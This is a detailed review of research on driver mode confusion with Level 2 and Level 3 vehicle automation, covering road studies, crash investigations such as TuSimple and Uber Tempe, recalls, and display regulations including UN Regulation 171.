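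In *Driver trust & mode confusion in an on-road study*, Wilson, Yang and colleagues (2020) observed 21 drivers of a Level 2 car on a public highway. Many switched the automation off by accident because they had trouble with the physical controls, and some then believed it was still on. The table shows two of the Tesla cases and a typical case from this study.

| What the driver did | What the driver believed | What the car was doing | How the driver found out |
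|---|---|---|---|
| Tried to switch on Autopilot with the lever, then let go of the wheel | Autopilot was steering | Nothing, as Autopilot had not switched on | Looked at the display |
| Signalled to leave the carriageway to see if Autopilot would do it, and nudged the wheel by accident | Autopilot was still steering | Not steering, as the nudge had switched Autopilot off | Did not find out, but took the wheel when the car failed to leave |
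| Switched off Level 2 by accident | The car was controlling its speed | Nothing, as the driver was back in manual control | The car failed to slow down |

The driver in the second case told the supervisor, "Don't worry, I had a handle on it."

Five mistakes in about eight hours of driving is a high rate, but the researchers were studying changes of control, so they prompted drivers to switch between manual driving and Autopilot. The drivers therefore had more chances than usual to make a mistake.

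*Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?* (Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson, 2025) reports that drivers in the highway study often noticed a change of mode from the car's speed rather than from its display. The car gave both a sound and a visual signal when the automation switched off, but drivers still missed an unintended deactivation. A sound may not help much if the driver doesn't know what it means or isn't expecting a change.

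Banks and colleagues also recorded how drivers responded to warnings after letting go of the wheel. After 60 seconds the car showed a message telling them to hold it, and 15 seconds later it added a sound. Eleven of the 12 drivers received the message, 20 times in total, and seven times they ignored or missed it until the sound began. One driver, who seemed to be watching the road, looked confused by the sound and took the wheel only when the supervisor explained.

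### Sixteen drivers in a car with Level 2 and Level 3

Kim and colleagues studied a car with two levels of automation. In September 2022, 16 people aged 23 to 70 drove a Volvo XC90 on a highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, at up to 80 km/h. All of them regularly drove cars with adaptive cruise control. The car's Level 2 system was real, but at Level 3 a hidden driver in the back seat took control (a Wizard-of-Oz setup). Participants thought aloud during the 45-minute drive, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards.

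The researchers explained both systems beforehand. Drivers could use Level 2 at any time except during Level 3, but had to supervise it and keep their hands on the wheel. They could use Level 3 only when the car offered it, which was for about eight minutes in each direction. During Level 3, they could take their hands off the wheel and do something else. They held down two buttons on the wheel to start or end Level 3, and the car always returned to manual driving afterward.

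Each participant used two displays, interface A and interface B, for half the drive each. The order varied between participants. The table shows how often the researchers saw each problem.

| Problem | Cases with interface A | Cases with interface B | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off Level 2 unintentionally | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to start Level 3 when it was unavailable | 16 | 3 | 4 or 15 |
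| Took hands off the wheel at Level 2 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel at Level 3 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Unsure of the mode after a takeover request | 0 | 3 | 3 |

(The paper's text says that four drivers tried to start Level 3 when it was unavailable, while its table says 15. Four fits better with a later analysis of the same drives.)

The three drivers who switched off Level 2 unintentionally had pressed the brake or held down the accelerator. They eventually saw on the display that the automation was off, but did not understand why. One said, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." Some repeated the mistake. The display did not show the cause, so the drivers had little to learn from. A message saying that the brake had switched off the automation might have helped.

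Confusion after Level 3 had a different cause. Three drivers understood that they had to take over, but not which mode the car was in afterwards. Two of them expected it to return to Level 2, the mode they had used before. A driver who expects this may let go of the wheel when the car isn't steering. Most respondents in the survey about interventions expected to drive themselves after a takeover request, so only a minority may make this mistake. Each of the three cases followed the driver's first takeover request, which suggests that people quickly learn which mode comes next.

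Confusion about the current mode is harder to identify, because the researchers inferred much of it from where drivers put their hands. Five drivers let go of the wheel at Level 2, in 11 cases. These drivers may have thought they were at Level 3, but Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they may also have misunderstood the instructions, been testing the car, or grown used to letting go. In two of the cases, the driver's hands hovered beside the wheel. Three drivers held the wheel at Level 3, which was unnecessary but harmless, but one of them said they were still trying to work out the difference between the two systems.

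Drivers let go of the wheel at Level 2 more often with interface B, which showed the instruction about hands as a small icon, than with interface A, which showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel. Kim and colleagues think the larger picture may have helped. That would fit the survey of 45 instrument clusters, but the difference between the two interfaces was only three cases.

### Preconceptions and the two displays

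Novakazi and colleagues reexamined the same drives to find out why the errors happened. Interface A had misled drivers in an earlier study. The researchers had designed interface B to show more explicitly what the car could do and what the driver was responsible for. If unclear displays were the main problem, interface B should have prevented many of the errors.

The researchers matched the video of each error with what the driver said at the time and in the later interview, then assigned the error to one main cause.

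| Error | Cases | Drivers | Causes assigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong or unnecessary action | 37 | 5 | Experience with other systems (12), expectations from media and elsewhere (12), trust in the system where it was unsuitable (11), misunderstanding its purpose (2) |
| Mode confusion | 25 | 8 | Misunderstanding the system's purpose (24), experience with other systems (1) |
| Failure to do what the car asked | 2 | 2 | Misunderstanding the system's purpose (2) |

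One driver had just been told that Level 3 was for highways, but still expected it to work in cities after reading that such automation worked well there. Others treated Level 2 like the cruise control in their own cars. The two drivers who did not take over as requested were already holding the wheel at Level 3 when the takeover request came. They thought it meant they were holding the wheel incorrectly, so they moved their hands instead of pressing the buttons. Like the TNO driver near Düsseldorf who pressed the accelerator, they responded to the request without ending Level 3.

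The wrong or unnecessary actions were split almost evenly between the displays. Mode confusion was no rarer with the redesigned display (15 cases) than with the other (10 cases). Novakazi and colleagues conclude that a better display cannot solve the problem alone, because drivers already have mistaken ideas when they get into the car. They recommend education, clearer public information and standardised systems.

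The examples support the claim that preconceptions matter, but the study is much weaker evidence that displays do not matter. All four causes in the researchers' scheme concern the driver's understanding or expectations, so the analysis could not have attributed an error to an unclear display. This limitation matters most for mode confusion, nearly all of which the researchers attributed to misunderstanding the purpose of the two systems. Some drivers may have had that misunderstanding before the study, but others may have found the difference between Level 2 and Level 3 unclear on the screen.

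The sample is also effectively smaller than the count of 64 errors implies, because five drivers made all 37 of the wrong or unnecessary actions. One or two drivers who kept repeating errors could hide a real difference between the displays. Each driver spent only about 20 minutes with each display. Interface B was also just one attempt at a better display, and its instruction about hands was less prominent than that of the display it was meant to improve on.

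The two analyses of these drives differ on how the displays compared. In the first, drivers switched off Level 2 by accident or tried to start Level 3 at the wrong time in 20 cases with interface A and five with interface B. The second used a broader category of wrong actions and found no such difference. Kim and colleagues attribute the attempts to start Level 3 to trial and error, and do not credit interface B with the lower number. They point out that neither display gave information about starting Level 3 while Level 2 was on.

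The study shows that making a display more explicit is not enough to prevent confusion. But it gives no reason to expect a short briefing to do better, since every driver had received one. Preventing some of the errors might require changing the automation itself. For example, Kim and colleagues recommend that a car follow one consistent rule about which mode comes next, whatever mode the driver was using before. Eom and Lee's simpler cruise control likewise removed a source of confusion instead of explaining it.

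### Responses to alerts over thousands of miles

In a naturalistic driving study, researchers put cameras and recorders in vehicles and let people drive as they normally would, with no experimenter aboard. *Naturalistic Study of Level 2 Driving Automation Functions* (Russell, Blanco and colleagues, 2018) was an early study of this kind on Level 2 cars. The researchers lent ten cars of five models to 120 drivers around Washington, DC, for four weeks each. The drivers covered 216,585 miles, including 70,384 with automated steering and speed control both on.

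Russell and colleagues examined 449 alerts that told drivers to hold the wheel or steer. In 331 of them, or 74%, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel. Cars of this kind typically sense the force a driver applies to the wheel, so a light grip may not register. In weekly questionnaires, drivers made 46 comments about alerts being confusing or annoying, and the researchers think these false alarms were probably the reason. A driver told to do something they are already doing may wonder whether the message means something else.

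In the other 118 alerts, the driver's hands were off the wheel. Drivers reacted within five seconds in 95 of these cases, taking 0.94 seconds on average, and put a hand back on the wheel within five seconds in 83, taking 1.79 seconds on average. These averages exclude slower responses. In a few of the slow cases, the driver was deliberately waiting to see what the car would do. None of the alerts came during a crash or near-crash, so the results show how people respond to reminders rather than to emergencies.

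Three of the models showed a silent visual prompt before giving a full alert. Drivers did not respond to 108 of the 129 prompts in the sample, or 84%. This figure probably overstates how often silent prompts fail, because the researchers looked only at prompts that came just before a full alert, and a prompt that worked would usually have prevented the alert. Also, only 68 of the full alerts in these models came when the driver's hands were off the wheel, so in at least 40 of the 108 cases the driver was already holding it and had no need to respond. In Banks and colleagues' smaller study, which counted every prompt, 13 of 20 did not lead to a further warning.

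An unanswered alert could cause mode confusion. In four of the five models, the car stopped steering if the driver did not respond, and in three of those it did so abruptly. Russell and colleagues did not see this lead to an incident, but a driver who had misunderstood the alert might think the car was still steering.

Llaneras, Glaser and colleagues (2025) followed 27 drivers aged 21 to 75 for 14 months in *Operational Evaluation of a Pre-Production L2 System HMI*. The drivers covered 354,768 miles with a Level 2 system on, about 13,000 each, compared with about 590 each in the earlier study. The car monitored the driver and issued increasingly strong alerts to pay attention or take over. Drivers responded quickly and at high rates, and the researchers found no evidence that they became less responsive over time. This is encouraging for truck drivers, who would receive the same alerts for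 years, although 27 people using a system before its release may not be typical.

The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* (2023) seems to show the opposite. In that study, 30 drivers with no previous experience of automation used Level 2 cars on their commutes for six to eight weeks. The cars issued warnings more often as the drivers gained experience, and the drivers said they felt more comfortable not monitoring the automation closely. Both results can be true, since a driver may look up promptly at every alert but need more alerts each week because the driver has begun to rely on them as a signal to look up. The alert rate is therefore worth reporting along with response times.

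### What the mileage leaves out

The recordings show where drivers' hands and eyes were, but not what drivers thought the car was doing. A driver who wrongly believes the car is at Level 3 may look up promptly when reminded but still hold that belief, and recording more miles would not reveal the mistake.

In Russell and colleagues' study, drivers covered 50,454 miles with only automated steering or only automated speed control on. They could easily have made the same mistake as the driver of the invented truck with one icon, who thinks the truck is steering when it is controlling only its speed. The researchers knew which functions were active, but they did not stop drivers to ask which ones they thought were on.

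Their measure of improper use has the same problem. Of 1,295 short samples of driving with both functions on, they classed 247, or 19%, as improper. In 140 of these the car was on an unsuitable type of road, in 81 it was raining, and in 45 the driver's hands were off the wheel; some samples fell into more than one of these groups. Drivers who used the automation in the rain may not have known that rain was outside its operational design domain, or may have known and not cared.

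The study's evidence about drivers' beliefs came mostly from its questionnaires. The most common complaint about the steering, with 72 comments, was that it failed to keep the car in the middle of the lane or had some other lane-keeping problem. Even after a demonstration and a test drive, drivers expected the car to centre itself, which most of the models could not do. Future studies could ask drivers a short question after some mode changes and compare the answers with the car's record.

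Four weeks of commuting also provides little evidence about long shifts. Russell and colleagues had another 48 people drive a Tesla for about four hours along interstates in Virginia and Tennessee, half of them at night. The drivers reacted to all seven alerts that came when their hands were off the wheel. But seven alerts are too few to show whether responses slow down during a drive, and four hours is well short of a truck driver's shift.

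### Professional truck drivers

Researchers have observed very few truck drivers using automation on the road. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, studied three long-haul drivers in China in late 2023. All were men in their forties with more than two years' experience of driver assistance. They drove an 18-metre Jie Fang J7 truck weighing about 32 tonnes, with adaptive cruise control and lane centring. Their route was a real freight route of 802 km between Suzhou and Xiaogan, which took nearly 11 hours. Each drove two days with assistance and two days without.

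The researchers examined 868 approaches to places where a ramp joined the highway. They recorded whether the driver did anything defensive, such as changing lanes, slowing down, speeding up to get past, or moving a hand or foot into position to act. When a vehicle was on the ramp, assistance made no significant difference. When the ramp was empty, the odds of a defensive action were about eight times as high with assistance. For example, if the chance of a defensive action were 20% without assistance, it would be about 67% with it.

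This suggests that the drivers prepared to intervene before they needed to, which seems encouraging for supervision. But more than half of the defensive actions were only preparation, including putting a foot on the accelerator. A driver in manual control usually has a foot there already, so the researchers may have been more likely to notice preparation when the automation was on.

Assistance also seemed to help late in the day. When the truckers drove manually, they acted later with each hour on the road, by about 0.8% of the approach to the ramp. There was no such trend with assistance. Drowsiness made defensive action less likely with or without assistance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the automation left the drivers with more attention to spare, and that professionals may supervise more carefully than motorists because of their responsibilities.

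These findings are tentative and need further study because they come from only three drivers. The *p*-values are very small because the analysis counted hundreds of ramps as evidence, but the statistical method needs many more than three people to be reliable. The drivers also knew the system well, whereas a new user might trust it less or misunderstand it more. The researchers did not ask the drivers which mode was active or compare displays.

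There appear to be no published road studies of mode awareness among safety drivers in self-driving trucks. Companies report how far their trucks travel without intervention, as Kodiak did for its deliveries between Dallas and Houston. These reports show that the safety driver did not take control, but not whether the driver knew at each moment what the truck could handle or would have noticed if it had stopped steering.

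## Crash investigations and recalls in which the automation's state was at issue

Crash investigations provide some of the evidence about safety drivers that road studies lack. Investigators reconstruct what the automation was doing and sometimes what its display showed. A crash can prove that a particular sequence of failures is possible, but not how often it happens. It can seldom show that another display would have prevented the crash, because nobody can replay the event with a different display.

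### The TuSimple crash

On April 6, 2022, a prototype truck belonging to the developer TuSimple was travelling on Interstate 10 in Tucson, Arizona, with a safety driver and a test engineer aboard. The self-driving system had disengaged a few minutes earlier, leaving a command to turn left pending. The two operators re-engaged it without completing all the required steps, according to Transport Topics' *TuSimple Cleared by FMCSA Over 2022 Arizona Incident*. The system's computer had not initialised, but the truck's control unit still turned the steering sharply to the left at 65 mph.

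The truck crossed the neighbouring lane and the shoulder. The safety driver took the wheel and steered back, but the left front tyre and front corner hit the concrete barrier. Nobody was hurt, and TuSimple reported only a scuffed tyre and a damaged radar unit. Phil Koopman, a vehicle safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions* (2022) that the truck could easily have hit a pickup nearby in the next lane. He thinks the safety driver reacted as quickly as anyone could realistically hope.

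According to an internal company report described in The Wall Street Journal's *Self-Driving Truck Accident Draws Attention to Safety at TuSimple* (2022), the truck turned suddenly because it executed a left-turn command that was two and a half minutes old. The system should have erased the command. A truck at 65 mph covers about 2.7 miles in that time, so the command was meant for a different stretch of road.

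In its report to NHTSA, reproduced in *The TuSimple crash raises safety culture questions*, TuSimple blamed the failed engagement on "human error". Its chief executive, Xiaodi Hou, also blamed the crew for trying to resume self-driving before the computer was ready, but called the cause a "correctable flaw", according to FreightWaves' *TuSimple sees no change in business model in wake of safety probe*.

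Researchers at Carnegie Mellon replied that blaming the whole accident on human error was misleading, because the self-driving system had turned the wheel. They told The Wall Street Journal that any of several common safeguards would have prevented the accident. They said the system should have refused to engage when it wasn't working properly, and should never have allowed such a sharp turn at 65 mph. It should also have ignored any command more than a couple of hundredths of a second old, and the one it followed was thousands of times older.

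The researchers have the better argument. The crew did skip steps, but their mistake led to a crash only because the truck allowed the automation to be engaged and then carried out the old command. FreightWaves' *Feds close probe into TuSimple autonomous truck crash* reports that TuSimple later accepted that its computer system and the safety driver were both responsible.

TuSimple (2023) announced in March 2023 that the FMCSA had closed its investigation without a penalty; NHTSA did not open one. This does not settle the argument about the cause, because the FMCSA had described its inquiry as a "safety compliance investigation", and a company can comply with the rules and still have a badly designed system.

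### What the operators could have known

A safety report that TuSimple published before the crash describes the cab's interface. A status display showed the safety driver whether the system was engaged, disengaged, ready to engage, unable to engage, or reporting an error or warning. The engineer had a more detailed display and passed on anything important, so that the driver could watch the road. The system also announced turns and lane changes aloud.

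The public accounts do not establish what the status display showed on April 6 or whether either operator looked at it. The table lists three possibilities, all inferred from the safety report.

| If the display showed | The crew could have known | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| "Unable to engage" or an error | That the system was not ready | A more noticeable signal, better training, or blocking the engagement |
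| "Ready to engage" | Nothing from this display, because it was wrong | A better check of whether the system is ready |
| "Disengaged", with nothing about readiness | That the system was off, but not whether it was safe to switch on | A separate readiness signal, or blocking the engagement |

TuSimple's phrase "human error" fits the first case, in which the crew missed, misread or disregarded a correct display, much better than the second, in which they trusted an incorrect one.

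None of the five states would have told the driver about a leftover command. The left turn might have appeared on the engineer's display, which showed the route the software was planning, but perhaps not while the computer was uninitialised. The crew also had little reason to look for an old command. The company's safety report said the system validated "all data and timestamps".

TuSimple could probably tell which case was true, because it recorded the system's data as well as audio and video in the cab.

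In its report to NHTSA, TuSimple argued that it did not have to report the crash because the self-driving system had not been in operation at any point in the preceding 30 seconds. Yet the truck had steered itself across a lane. If the display used the company's definition of "engaged", it could have read "disengaged" throughout the swerve. An operator who believed it would have wrongly concluded that the truck was not steering itself.

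People familiar with the matter told The Wall Street Journal that safety drivers at TuSimple had also complained that turning the steering wheel did not always disengage the system, and that managers dismissed the complaints. TuSimple said it reviewed employees' concerns. A driver who turns the wheel and assumes the truck is now in manual mode could end up steering against the automation. There is no public evidence that this happened on April 6.

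The crash is also weak evidence of how common such failures are. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Looks into TuSimple Accident* (2022) reports that TuSimple called it the first on-road incident for which it was responsible in 7.2 million miles of testing. If such crashes occur at random, one in 7.2 million miles is consistent with a true rate between about one in 1.3 million miles and one in 280 million. The underlying fault could be much more common than the crashes, because the crew might never have noticed an old command that kept the truck straight on a straight road.

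### Interlocks as an alternative to displays

After the crash, TuSimple grounded its fleet and changed the software so that nobody could engage the system unless it was fully functional. This is an *interlock*, a mechanism that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold, like the one that keeps a car from starting unless the driver is pressing the brake.

An "unable to engage" message and an interlock can use the same information about the system. The message leaves the dangerous action possible and relies on the operator to read it, understand it and hold back. With an interlock, pressing the button has no effect while the system is not ready. In a state-machine model of the truck, the interlock would remove the transition from "not ready" to "engaged", whatever the operator believed.

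Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 trucks each try to engage their automation 20 times a day, and that the system is unready in one attempt out of 1,000. The fleet would then make one dangerous attempt a day. If crews overlook the display 5% of the time, a truck will engage when it shouldn't about once every 20 days. With an interlock that fails once in 1,000 attempts, this would happen about once every 1,000 days.

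Koopman similarly argues that crews never follow procedures perfectly, so a company that relies on one should at least say how it will improve compliance, for instance with a checklist that two people complete before engaging the automation. Koopman considers even that too weak a protection against a danger this serious, and calls TuSimple's software change a "technical band-aid" for one particular failure.

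An interlock also depends on a correct check of the system's condition. If the TuSimple display had wrongly shown "ready to engage", an interlock using the same check would have let the crew engage the automation. The confidence bars that stayed green during silent failures in simulator experiments had the same weakness. The other safeguards that the Carnegie Mellon researchers listed are worth having for this reason, since a truck that discards old commands and limits sharp steering at speed would be protected even if the readiness check failed.

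Some conditions are also hard to check automatically. In the test cars that Uber operated in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an interlock enforced only part of the operational design domain. The automation could engage only on routes that the company had already mapped, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, but the operator was responsible for not using it in heavy rain or snow.

An interlock can also cause mode confusion. If it keeps the automation from engaging and the driver doesn't notice, the driver may let go of the wheel when nothing is steering. One of the Tesla drivers whom Banks and colleagues observed did this after trying to switch on Autopilot with the lever. The truck therefore needs to signal clearly, preferably with a sound, that the automation has not engaged.

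### Tesla's Autosteer recall

Tesla's Autosteer, the steering part of its Level 2 automation, already had an interlock that kept it from engaging in unsuitable conditions. If a driver tried to switch it on anyway, it gave visual and audible alerts. NHTSA nevertheless investigated Autosteer for more than two years. The investigation began in August 2021 with eleven incidents in which Teslas using Autosteer had encountered stationary emergency vehicles.

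In December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all that it had built with Autosteer for the American market. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023), which Tesla submitted, describes three ways in which a driver's misuse could raise the risk of a collision:

- the driver does not keep supervising and is unprepared to intervene
- the driver does not recognise that Autosteer is "canceled or not engaged"
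- the driver does not recognise that Autosteer is working in a situation it may not handle well

These correspond closely to the three messages a display can give, about the driver's duty, the active mode and how well the automation is working. The recall is therefore partly about mode confusion, but the report defines the defect more narrowly, as the possibility that Autosteer's controls were not prominent or extensive enough to prevent misuse while it was engaged.

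Digital Dealer reports that NHTSA focused on 322 crashes involving Autopilot, including some "from potential inadvertent disengagement". In those, the driver may have switched the automation off by accident and kept relying on it, as some drivers in the road studies did. The disengagements can only be called potentially inadvertent, because a car's data cannot show what the driver believed.

Other crashes suggest inattention, which need not involve confusion about the mode. NHTSA had enough data on 109 crashes to estimate when an attentive driver could have seen the hazard. In 59 of them, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before impact, according to an agency analysis that autoevolution reproduced.

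Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but agreed to a free software update. The update made visual alerts more prominent, simplified switching Autosteer on and off, and added checks on whether the driver was paying attention. Drivers who repeatedly failed to supervise could lose access to Autosteer. Simpler controls might help someone like the driver in Janssen and colleagues' example, whose second pull of the lever did not register.

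The update had reached 1,982,431 cars, or about 98% of those recalled, by October 2024, according to NHTSA (2025). That is a quick way to change a display, but it does not show that the change worked, and NHTSA later opened a query into the remedy. A fall in crashes would not show that the more prominent alerts had helped, because Tesla changed several other things at the same time. A fleet that received such an update overnight would also have to tell its drivers that the display and controls had changed.

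### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The car was a modified Volvo XC90 with one safety driver aboard, and its automation had been on for 19 minutes.

A tablet on the centre console showed the route and the car's movement, and let the operator log unusual events with one or two taps. The operator told investigators she had been using it, but its log showed no alerts or input just before the crash. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she had been streaming a video on her phone, and had spent about a third of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards it.

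The operator seems to have known which mode was active, so a clearer mode icon would not have given her new information. Earlier in the drive, the system had warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She then logged the event and switched the automation back on. The NTSB ruled out her knowledge of how the system operated as a factor. It said the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road and the automation because of the phone, and it blamed Uber for doing too little about operators' tendency to stop watching a system that usually works.

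A more serious criticism of the interface concerns the timing of its alert. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.2 seconds before impact, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had designed it to then hold back emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking hard for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over. But the alert sounded only after that second had passed, 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about 12 feet from the woman. The operator, who had just looked up, began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

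The design therefore relied on the operator to act within one second but did not alert her during that second. An alert at the start of it might have led her to brake and reduce the force of the impact, but would probably have come too late to prevent the crash. The NTSB estimates that the car needed 2.1 seconds to stop, even with maximum braking.

Turning on Uber's more advanced automation also took away an earlier warning that the operator would have had in manual driving. It switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, indicated that its warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact. It is not known whether the operator would have responded in time. Uber kept Volvo's system active when it resumed testing.

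### The Ford BlueCruise crashes

In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-E cars using BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 automation, ran into stationary vehicles at over 70 mph and killed three people. One crash was in San Antonio, Texas, and the other in Philadelphia. Both happened at night, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The NTSB published its findings in March 2026 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary*.

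BlueCruise has a hands-free mode, which works up to 80 mph on certain mapped highways, and a mode that requires hands on the wheel. The instrument panel shows a different icon for each. The car can switch from hands-free to hands-required by itself, for instance when the driver accelerates past 80 mph, so a driver who missed the change could wrongly believe that hands-free driving was still allowed.

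The driver in San Antonio apparently did notice such changes. In a ten-minute recording that ended five and a half minutes before the crash, the car switched twice from hands-free to hands-required and showed a visual message to hold the wheel. Both times it detected the driver's hands within two seconds. These two responses are weak evidence against the idea that the driver was generally confused about the mode.

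The driver was not watching the road. The car warned him twice, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, with a sound and a message telling him to look up. In the last five seconds he looked mainly at the centre screen, where navigation directions would have appeared, and looked ahead for at most 0.4 seconds in total. The car gave no further alert because any glance at the road of 0.2 seconds or more reset its five-second timer. Its monitoring software rated him as attentive throughout.

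In Philadelphia, the driver was impaired by alcohol, was probably using a phone and was travelling at 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The monitoring system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to overreliance on the automation. It recommended that Ford change its monitoring system to add up repeated short distractions and recognise a phone in the driver's line of sight. Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to KVIA.

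The investigation also found that Ford designed the car's adaptive cruise control not to slow, above 65 mph, for a stationary vehicle that its sensors had never detected moving. Ford was concerned that the car might otherwise brake suddenly for a sign or a bridge. Drivers could hardly have known about this limit, because the owner's manual warned that cruise control was not a collision-avoidance system but did not specifically mention it. The two mode icons distinguish hands-free from hands-required driving, and the hands-free mode continues up to 80 mph, so a driver who knew the mode could still wrongly expect the car to slow for a stopped vehicle.

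Knowing about the limit would probably not have saved drivers who weren't looking at the road. It is also unclear from the crashes whether cruise control would have stopped the cars if they had been going slower, because it would still have had to identify the stationary vehicles as hazards. Emergency braking was a separate system without the 65 mph cut-off, and Ford said it would not have expected that system to respond in such conditions either. But the limit still matters for attentive drivers, who might wait a second or two for the car to brake before braking themselves. It would be harder to recover from that delay in a loaded truck.

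Investigators had difficulty reconstructing even these well-studied crashes. In San Antonio, the module that controlled BlueCruise recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Some of the data Ford did receive showed mode changes, but not whether the driver or the car had made them. That distinction is essential for studying mode confusion because drivers more easily miss changes they did not command.

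The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new passenger vehicles with Level 2 automation to record when the automation is available, when it engages, when a driver's attempt to engage it fails, and what alerts and faults occur. These records could show whether drivers often try to engage automation that isn't ready, and how long they take to respond when it doesn't engage. The recommendation does not cover trucks.

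## What design guidance and regulations require of displays

Much of the advice on displays is voluntary. But in Europe and many other places, a manufacturer cannot sell a truck until an authority has approved the design against UN regulations, one of which mentions mode confusion. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, none of which specifies how a Level 2 truck must show its mode.

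### Voluntary guidance

In *How can humans understand their automated cars?*, Carsten and Martens (2019) proposed six principles for in-vehicle interfaces. An interface should help drivers understand what the automation can do and what state it is in, trust it to the right degree, and pay the right amount of attention. It should also minimise surprises, keep people comfortable and be easy to use. They judged that many cars on sale did not follow these principles well enough and could confuse drivers.

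The six principles are based on earlier research, but they were proposed without testing whether an interface that follows all of them reduces confusion. They can also conflict. In Gaspar and colleagues' simulator experiment, drivers with a confidence bar looked up sooner but felt less comfortable. For someone supervising a truck, attention surely matters more than comfort.

*Human Factors Design Guidance for Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Campbell et al., 2018), written for NHTSA, gives more practical advice. It recommends keeping the active mode in view, signalling mode changes, and presenting urgent messages to more than one sense. Later car experiments support the last recommendation fairly well, because drivers responded sooner when a chime accompanied a visual warning. The best support for keeping the mode in view comes from Eom and Lee's cruise control tests, although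 those drivers looked at the display because the experimenter had just asked them about the mode.

*Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) offers 14 rules of thumb for any automated system. One is that the display should always show the current mode and clearly signal every change. It should also show what the automation is trying to do in that mode and what would make it switch to another.

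Jalaeian and colleagues drew their design rules from 120 articles. They revised the rules twice, first after eight practitioners had used them to evaluate designs and again after 13 had. This shows that practitioners could apply the rules, but not that the resulting displays confuse people less. Jalaeian and colleagues say the rules still need empirical testing.

Another of their rules is that displays should interrupt sparingly. That could conflict with announcing every change, because a truck whose lane centring drops out at each patch of worn paint might chime very often. A third is that displays should reveal when the automation has misread the world, even if the automation hasn't detected the error. Yang and colleagues did this by drawing boxes around detected objects. The boxes improved drivers' understanding, but drivers did not intervene significantly sooner.

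Designers can take symbols from ISO 2575, an international standard for the symbols and colours of vehicle controls and indicators. It includes symbols for driver assistance functions such as adaptive cruise control, but the surveys of misread icons show that a standard symbol can still be unclear. The standard's colours also suit supervised automation poorly. Green means normal operation and amber means caution, so a working Level 2 system gets a green light even though its driver has to keep watching the road.

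### The British evidence review

The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) reviewed 59 academic studies of Level 2 automation, 30 of which involved real driving. The named vehicles are all cars, and only one study took place in Britain.

The review gives strong evidence that drivers misunderstand these systems. In a study comparing Level 2 with Level 4, only 10% of participants understood both the modes and who was responsible for what in each. In a French simulator study of Renault employees, 38% of drivers in the hands-on group were unaware that the system could deactivate itself. They ignored the signal or mistook it for something else. In a survey of more than 700 people, only 9% knew that Tesla's Autopilot could not accurately detect pedestrians at night.

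Recommended remedies include clearer interfaces, signals to more than one sense, driver monitoring and training. The Department for Transport calls clearer communication, better monitoring and tailored training essential, but also asks for research to evaluate them. It wants interfaces that combine standardised safety features with room for personal preference. In a shared truck, one driver's preferences could confuse the next, so drivers probably shouldn't be able to change the mode indicators, at least.

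### What UN Regulation 171 requires at Level 2

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), sets binding rules for "driver control assistance systems", which are Level 2 systems. It took effect in September 2024 and covers passenger and goods vehicles of every weight, including heavy trucks.

However, Regulation 171 does not apply to automatic steering that an authority has approved under the older Regulation 79, even when the truck also controls its speed. Manufacturers can choose to have the steering covered by Regulation 171 instead, but a truck with Level 2 automation may never have had to meet it.

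The regulation divides a system that is switched on into "active" and "stand-by". In stand-by, the system is "passive" if nothing prevents it from becoming active and "inactive" if something does, such as missing lane markings. The display must distinguish active from stand-by, but the list of required information does not include the two kinds of stand-by. A driver could therefore see "stand-by" without knowing whether the truck can start steering. Eom and Lee's group found a similar fault in the "standby" mode of conventional cruise control.

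The required information covers all three messages that a display can give about the automation.

| Message | What the vehicle must tell the driver |
|---|---|
| Which mode is on | Whether the system or feature is active or in stand-by, and whether a manoeuvre is under way |
| How well the automation is working | Any detected failure, and any limit it detects that it has reached or is approaching |
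| What the driver must do | Any specific action needed, such as taking control |

The vehicle does not have to display reliability continuously. It has to report only the limits it detects, so the system can still fail without warning the operator. A manufacturer that declares a limit the system cannot detect must explain to the approval authority why this does not make the system unsafe.

When the system detects that it has exceeded a limit, it must switch to stand-by and notify the driver immediately. The manufacturer must also prevent the system from switching rapidly back and forth, which should reduce the number of alerts.

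The regulation is more lenient with heavy vehicles than with cars in one respect. If a car reaches the system's limits and a front tyre unintentionally starts to cross a lane marking, the car must give a visual warning of the system's status and a sound or vibration. A heavy truck meets this requirement if it has an ordinary lane departure warning, which may well alert the driver but does not indicate whether the automation is still steering.

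### How Regulation 171 deals with mode confusion

The most direct rule is that the interface "shall be designed not to cause mode confusion with other systems". It covers confusion between systems, such as a Level 2 and a Level 3 feature in the same truck. A separate rule requires the Level 2 status indicator to be unambiguously different from the indicator for any higher-level system.

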